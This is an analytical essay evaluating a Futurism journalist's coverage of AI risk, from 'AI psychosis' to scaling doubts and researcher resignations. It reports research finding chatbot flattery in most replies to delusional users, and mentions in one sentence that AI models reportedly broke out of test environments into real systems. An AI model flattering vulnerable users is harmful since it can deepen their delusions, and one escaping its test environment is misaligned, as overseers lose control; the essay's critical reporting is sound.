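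Landymore was right that there had been little academic research. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) recounts that the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in 2023 that chatbots might push vulnerable people into psychosis. Dupré's *Research Psychiatrist Warns He’s Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis* reports that Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said in August 2025 that he had seen a dozen people hospitalized after losing touch with reality because of AI. A doctor's observations are better evidence than press clippings, but they can't show how many of those people would have become ill anyway. The strongest claim this evidence supports is roughly the title of Slow Boring's article, *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, which also draws on Sakata.

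Landymore went further, calling it "undeniable" that flattering chatbots were leading people into mental health crises "in some shape or form". He ended by arguing that a slightly wrong name shouldn't stop anyone from raising awareness or holding the companies to account.

Later evidence has complicated Hull's distinction. The case report *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman whose doctors did diagnose "unspecified psychosis", while considering bipolar disorder. Delusions without hallucinations can be enough for such a diagnosis. After she left hospital, her psychiatrist stopped her antipsychotic and restarted an antidepressant and a stimulant, and she resumed using ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she again had delusions that she was communicating with her brother. She also believed that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone, and she returned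 to hospital. Nobody could say whether the drugs, the lost sleep or the chatbot mattered most, because all three were present.

Research on what chatbots say in these conversations has supported Landymore's emphasis on flattery. Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reported that a team led by Jared Moore of Stanford University analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users. The researchers sorted the chatbots' and users' behaviour into 28 types and found flattery or excessive agreement in more than 70 percent of the AI outputs. All 19 people had reported psychological harm, so the figure can't show how often chatbots harm users in general. Moore told Dupré that chatbots "encourage, or at least play a role in" the delusions, which is a more careful claim than "undeniable".

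Dupré's *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (2026) covers a possible mechanism, which psychiatrists call an "amplification spiral". A chatbot builds trust by copying the user's way of speaking, tailors its answers to that person, and avoids contradicting them. Together these behaviors may help build a false belief that the user would otherwise have had to develop alone. The mechanism is a hypothesis, despite "Really Causes" in the headline.

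The name remains in dispute. The subheading of Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) quotes a warning that until the term has a clear meaning, "we can't even begin to understand what's happening". Landymore had treated the wrong name as a minor drawback given the publicity it brought. That is reasonable for a public warning, but researchers can't count cases or compare treatments without agreeing on what a case is. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) keeps the term in quotation marks but uses none for "AI-induced psychological harm", and it reports that psychologists want safeguards for vulnerable users.

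### Doubts about human-level AI

Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End*, from 18 March 2025, reports a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of 475 respondents, 76 percent thought "scaling up" current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Scaling means training and running models with more data and computing power.

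Landymore gets the numbers right, but "AI researchers" slightly overstates the respondents' credentials, because about 20 percent were students, according to the AAAI (2025) report. Two thirds gave academia as their main affiliation and only 19 percent gave corporate research, so the people doing the scaling were a small share of the respondents.

"Dead End" is a bigger leap, because a method can fall short of general intelligence and still produce something worth billions. Landymore tries to justify the phrase by saying that AI developers all claim general intelligence as their goal, but the respondents had not judged whether the money would be wasted. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organise the report, came closer to that judgment when he told New Scientist that the investments seemed "misplaced" and that the benefits of scaling had plateaued.

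For the industry's side, Landymore quotes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who had said in December that companies could "just keep scaling up". Pichai was speaking months before the survey came out, so he wasn't responding to it. Fortune (2025) gave more space to optimists in its story on the same survey, quoting Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who thought general intelligence might arrive as early as 2026. It also noted that such predictions help to justify the spending. Landymore does mention alternatives to plain scaling, including letting a model spend longer working on an answer. He ends by predicting that the giants will carry on with "brute force" while startups look for ways to do more with less.

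His second article on the subject, *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*, appeared two days after the Hinton piece. Landymore introduces the expert, Benjamin Riley, as the founder of a venture called Cognitive Resonance but does not explain what he is an expert in. Riley had argued in The Verge that language is not the same as thought. Brain scans show different regions working on language and mathematics, and people who lose their language can often still solve problems and understand others' feelings. Riley concluded that ever better models of language give little reason to expect intelligence.

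The conclusion about machines doesn't follow from the evidence about people. A program may have to learn some mathematics to predict mathematical text, whichever parts of the brain people use for mathematics. Landymore doesn't raise this objection or quote anyone who does. Instead he cites two other skeptics. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models will never reach general intelligence. David Cropley, an Australian professor of engineering innovation, calculated that their creativity could never exceed an average person's "under current design principles". The article ends with Riley calling AI "a dead-metaphor machine".

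Later results contradict the claims that AI is no more original than an average person and can only recycle what it has read. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The next month three computer scientists posted a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and wrote that the model GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas. Scott Aaronson described their paper in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

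The AAAI respondents are harder to prove wrong because they were asked about scaling current approaches, and newer models also rely on the longer reasoning that Landymore had listed as an alternative. General intelligence requires more than mathematics, too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that none of six recent models met its standard for employees on any task from its own work. But "dead end" seems a poor description of methods that companies kept building on to get this far.

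### Three readings of his stance

These articles can be read as showing that Landymore gives any critic of the industry a hearing, that he regards doomers as part of the industry's hype, or that he has no settled view and follows whatever source he is summarising.

The suspicion about hype is easy to understand when AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Landymore comes closest to voicing it when he writes "rather convenient", but he was describing people who would accept humanity's replacement, not people trying to prevent it. In the Riley article, he accuses AI leaders of using the promise of general intelligence to justify their spending, which is a complaint about optimism. He mocks Hinton's gloom without suggesting that Hinton stands to gain from it.

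Landymore's tendency to follow his sources explains more of his coverage. Within two days he relayed Hinton's fear that AI could take every job and Riley's argument that language models can't think, without trying to reconcile them. The Riley article ends with a link to the Hinton one. When he does depart from his sources, it is usually to criticize the AI companies. He brings up their environmental damage in the article on cheerful apocalyptics, their "overlords" in the one on Hinton, and their accountability in the one on AI psychosis.

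That makes the first reading the best of the three, and an article from May 2026 fits it well. Landymore (2026), in *Tech CEOs Have a Problem*, reports that Paul Graham, cofounder of the startup investor Y Combinator, stops reading emails that founders have written with AI. "It feels like being lied to," Graham wrote. The rest of the headline refers to him as "Their Closest Allies", in the plural, and presents his complaint about emails as one about AI. Landymore also reports that Graham had called AI the "biggest opportunity for would-be startup founders" a month earlier, and that some people accused him of "cognitive dissonance". Landymore writes that Graham has "turned heel", but Graham saw no contradiction, and there is little of one, since an investor can back a tool and still dislike emails written with it.

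His August 2026 article on the historian Jill Lepore suggests which critics he likes best. Lepore argues that corporations are building an "artificial state", in which corporate-owned machines make decisions that once needed voters' consent. Landymore includes her caution that this state doesn't fully exist yet. His account of her argument matches the one in Hedges (2026), *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, though Hedges says more about the history, including the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century.

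Landymore opens without a joke about Lepore's pessimism, though her warning of "factory farming of humans" is at least as gloomy as anything Hinton told Sanders. Her warning doesn't require AI to become smarter than people, and she blames the powerful people who are building it. Landymore is similarly receptive to Hinton only when Hinton turns from what AI might become to what billionaires and armies might do with it.

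## How the reporting compares with other coverage of AI risk

Landymore is more interested in who owns AI than in whether it will outsmart people, and most news about AI's dangers has similar priorities. Researchers who sorted thousands of articles by the harm they describe found social and economic harms near the top and extinction well down the list. Their figures show which of his subjects are common or unusual, but not how typical he is, because nobody has sorted his 470 or more articles in the same way.

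### The harms that reach the news

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied English-language outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They searched a database of online news for AI articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. Paywalls and dead links kept them from downloading most of what they found, so the sample leans towards free sites. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described harm from AI, summarise each harm and sort the harms into seven categories. That left 12,385 articles, nearly two thirds of them American. The model scored 0.90 out of 1 on 300 harms that the researchers had also sorted by hand.

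The table gives the percentage of American articles that mentioned four of the seven kinds of harm. An article could mention several.

| Kind of harm | All US outlets | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental | 37.4 | 36.7 | 25.7 |
| Deliberate misuse, including surveillance | 31.1 | 36.2 | 43.1 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 24.9 | 36.1 |
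| Misinformation | 19.5 | 21.6 | 20.8 |

Landymore's article on Larry Ellison's cameras would count as misuse. His Hinton article would count mainly as social and economic harm, despite its apocalyptic headline, because most of it is about jobs. His article on AI psychosis belongs to the least covered category, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and appeared in only 9 percent of the American articles. That figure is probably out of date, because the sample predates most reporting on AI psychosis.

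The right-leaning column needs some caution because five sites, including Hot Air and the Daily Caller, supplied 430 of its roughly 460 articles. Some of the misuse they reported was the government making AI "woke", which is a very different concern from Ellison's body cameras.

Allaham and colleagues put extinction in the same category as system failures, a category that about 20 percent of American articles mentioned. They describe the political difference within it using examples instead of counts. Left-leaning outlets wrote about AI that works badly, and right-leaning ones about AI that might annihilate humankind. Landymore's jokes about OpenAI's slow shopping agent fit the left-leaning pattern, but he has also covered Hinton's warnings and the people who would welcome humanity's replacement.

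*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), an earlier study by the same team, covered 27 countries and 16,312 articles describing harm. It ranked existential risks fifth of six categories and environmental risks last. Landymore is therefore unusual, at least in his articles on OpenAI's restructuring and on the "cheerful apocalyptics", where he raises environmental damage even though the stories are about something else.

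*An industry-led debate*, a 2018 Reuters Institute fact sheet by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, examined who was leading British coverage of AI. It predates ChatGPT and can't describe current coverage, but its title would fit a fair amount of Landymore's work. He often takes his subject from a product launch, a corporate announcement or an executive's remark, even when he uses it to attack the company.

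### Whether extinction headlines distract readers

Critics of the industry often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with their opening text, all about extinction, all about immediate harms or all about benefits, except for a control group that saw none. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of. In the second, they instead rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter, and in the third they rated all three.

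The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. The best evidence that they distracted people from those harms came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

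Landymore made a version of the distraction argument in October 2025, when he called the debate about humanity's successors "rather convenient" for an industry that was already doing damage. He didn't say whether he meant that such stories make readers forget the damage or that the industry gains when politicians and funders spend their time on the far future. The experiments are evidence against only the first claim. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, noting that the results don't show what happens to regulation, funding and the agendas of institutions.

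The experiments also can't show how Futurism's tone affects readers. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone constant, so no participant read a warning of extinction alongside a joke.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They say concern rises when messages focus on jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, the unemployment described in the body of Landymore's Hinton article will probably worry readers more than the "Total Breakdown of Society" in its headline.

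### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, so nearly every outlet covering AI had to decide how to present them.

The Associated Press reported the resignation plainly. Its report, which Newsday ran the next day as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), had no adjectives in its headline. The reporter, Kaitlyn Huamani, quoted Coxon's posts, the UN's human rights chief and Senator Bernie Sanders, who promised a bill to pause AI development. She also asked Coxon and both companies for comment but got no answer in time.

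Fortune ran the same report under a more dramatic headline, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Fortune also wrote in the headline that Coxon quit "in alarm" at what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab". That is wrong, because Huamani wrote that the three years covered both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Coxon had moved to Anthropic only that year. Futurism is clearly not the only outlet to have put an exaggerated headline over a sober article.

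At Futurism, Tangermann published the story by 11 that morning, based on a Wall Street Journal interview and Coxon's posts. In his headline, a "Terrified" researcher accuses "the Company", meaning Anthropic, of threatening humankind's survival, though the article makes clear that Coxon had accused OpenAI too. Some of the fear Coxon described was also his colleagues' rather than his own. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that executives and senior researchers "express fear privately". Tangermann opens with researchers "watching in terror", without any jokes or doubters, and uses a picture of a digital skull reflected in a pair of glasses.

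Axios's headline was just as stark, and its first sentence called the researchers' concerns "chilling". Five days after the resignation, Tom's Guide published an explainer by Amanda Caswell, *How AI 'Could kill us all'*. It put the alarming words in quotation marks, which at least shows that they are someone else's, but called Coxon's post a "doomsday warning". By then the public's reaction had become the story. The subheading is about "millions of people" worrying, and Caswell opens by saying that everyone is suddenly talking about AI killing us.

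The first reports included very little scepticism. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), MPR News' version of the Associated Press story, has none. The updated version at Newsday has one sentence, in which unnamed sceptics suspect AI companies of calling their products dangerous to advertise how powerful they are. Coxon's denial that this was a "marketing stunt" comes immediately after. Nobody in the report questions whether AI could do what he fears.

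Other writers were more critical. Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* quotes his claim that no other human activity is as dangerous, then suggests that nuclear war and greenhouse gas emissions might be. A commentary in Fortune (2026) found some value in his message, "just not as much as it could" have had. Its writer credited him for giving up his Anthropic shares shortly before the company was due to go public, since nobody could then accuse him of getting rich from what he was condemning.

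The article by Tangermann, Landymore's colleague at Futurism, is evidence of the site's house style but not of how Landymore would have handled Coxon. Gizmodo's dry aside about nuclear war is closer in tone to Landymore's writing than Tangermann's article is.

### Landymore on an earlier resignation

Landymore had covered a similar event earlier in 2026, when Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Landymore's article, *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, has the words "Doom and Gloom" above its headline. He was suspicious of Sharma from the start, whereas Tangermann took his researcher's fear at face value.

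Some of the suspicion is fair. Sharma wrote in his letter that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but didn't say, in the parts Landymore quotes, what the pressures were or what anyone set aside. Landymore calls the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". But he also lists Sharma's work on chatbot flattery and on defences against bioterrorism, so readers can see that Sharma knew something about the risks.

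Landymore remarks that resignations like Sharma's are often "self-exonerating advertisements" for the person leaving, or for a new company. He has no evidence of that in Sharma's case, and partly admits this by reporting that Sharma hoped to study poetry. The article's last paragraph is worse, because it has no bearing on whether Anthropic is careful enough. It notes that Sharma's footnotes cite a book published under a collective pseudonym, and that one of the people behind the pseudonym is a spiritual teacher accused of sexual exploitation.

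The article is an exception to Landymore's habit of giving the industry's critics a hearing. He never questioned Hinton's motives, but here he questions those of a much less famous man. The two letters may explain some of the difference between Landymore and Tangermann, because Coxon named the danger and the companies, while Sharma wrote about "a whole series of interconnected crises". Events may explain more of it, since Coxon resigned after a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems.

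### Too credulous or too dismissive

The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026) that reporters have believed the industry's warnings too easily. He found it odd that a junior researcher's posts had set off a panic when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had made the case in 2014. In his view, journalists assumed that the people building AI must know best and rarely asked where their claims came from. He thinks this suits the companies, which have cultivated a myth of super-smart men making things nobody else can understand and are flattered by the idea that their machines might kill everyone.

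The left-wing technology critic Paris Marx goes further and has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that advertises AI products and plays down their ordinary harms (recounted in Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*).

Ball is right about much of the early coverage of Coxon. But a claim's origin doesn't determine whether it is true, and his explanation is a poor fit for some of the people making the claim. Hinton left Google to speak more freely, and Coxon gave up his shares. Ball says the real counter-argument is about framing instead of probabilities, which doesn't help a reader who wants to know how likely the catastrophe is.

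Ball's complaint mostly doesn't apply to Landymore. The Sharma article is full of the suspicion that Ball wants, though some of it is misdirected. Landymore also disputed Hinton's view of what language models know, but he challenged Hinton's forecast of mass unemployment less. Hinton's prize for work on neural networks doesn't make him an authority on the labour market, and Landymore could have asked an economist.

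*Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public discusses extreme risks, argues that *Nature*'s editors made the opposite mistake. It criticises a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a Washington Post article that called extinction "a purely hypothetical risk". It says both dismiss the danger to make room for present harms. *Nature*'s case depends partly on the argument that talking about extinction distracts people from those harms, which Hoes and Gilardi later tested and failed to confirm.

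This criticism is more damaging to Landymore. When he dismissed talk of humanity's replacement as a "sci-fi" debate with no effect on the present, he took nearly the same position as the Washington Post. Less than a year later, Sanders responded to Coxon's posts by promising legislation. In fairness, Landymore was writing about people who welcome a successor to humankind, while Sanders was responding to people who fear one.

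Wennerberg accepts that safety researchers mean what they say but thinks their warnings fail because they sound too calm, so that a 10 percent chance of extinction comes across as "a fun little factoid". Landymore has made the opposite complaint, finding Hinton too gloomy and Sharma too poetic. Their disagreement about tone is a good reason to judge a warning by its argument.

### An outside rating of Futurism

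Media Bias/Fact Check, the ratings site whose scores Allaham and colleagues used to sort outlets by politics, rated Futurism as a whole "Pro-Science" in *Daily Source Bias Check* (Van Zandt, 2019). The label is for sites that rely on scientific papers and credible outlets and show little political bias. Van Zandt found no failed fact checks and considered Futurism's language about Donald Trump relatively neutral.

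The rating is too old to cover Landymore's work, since his archive begins in 2022. "Kiss the Ring" is also not neutral wording. A clean fact-checking record would be useful, but it wouldn't reveal the most common fault in his articles, which is a headline stronger than the accurate quotations beneath it. The 27-country study excluded sites rated "pro-science", so if Futurism still had that rating, none of its articles were in the sample.
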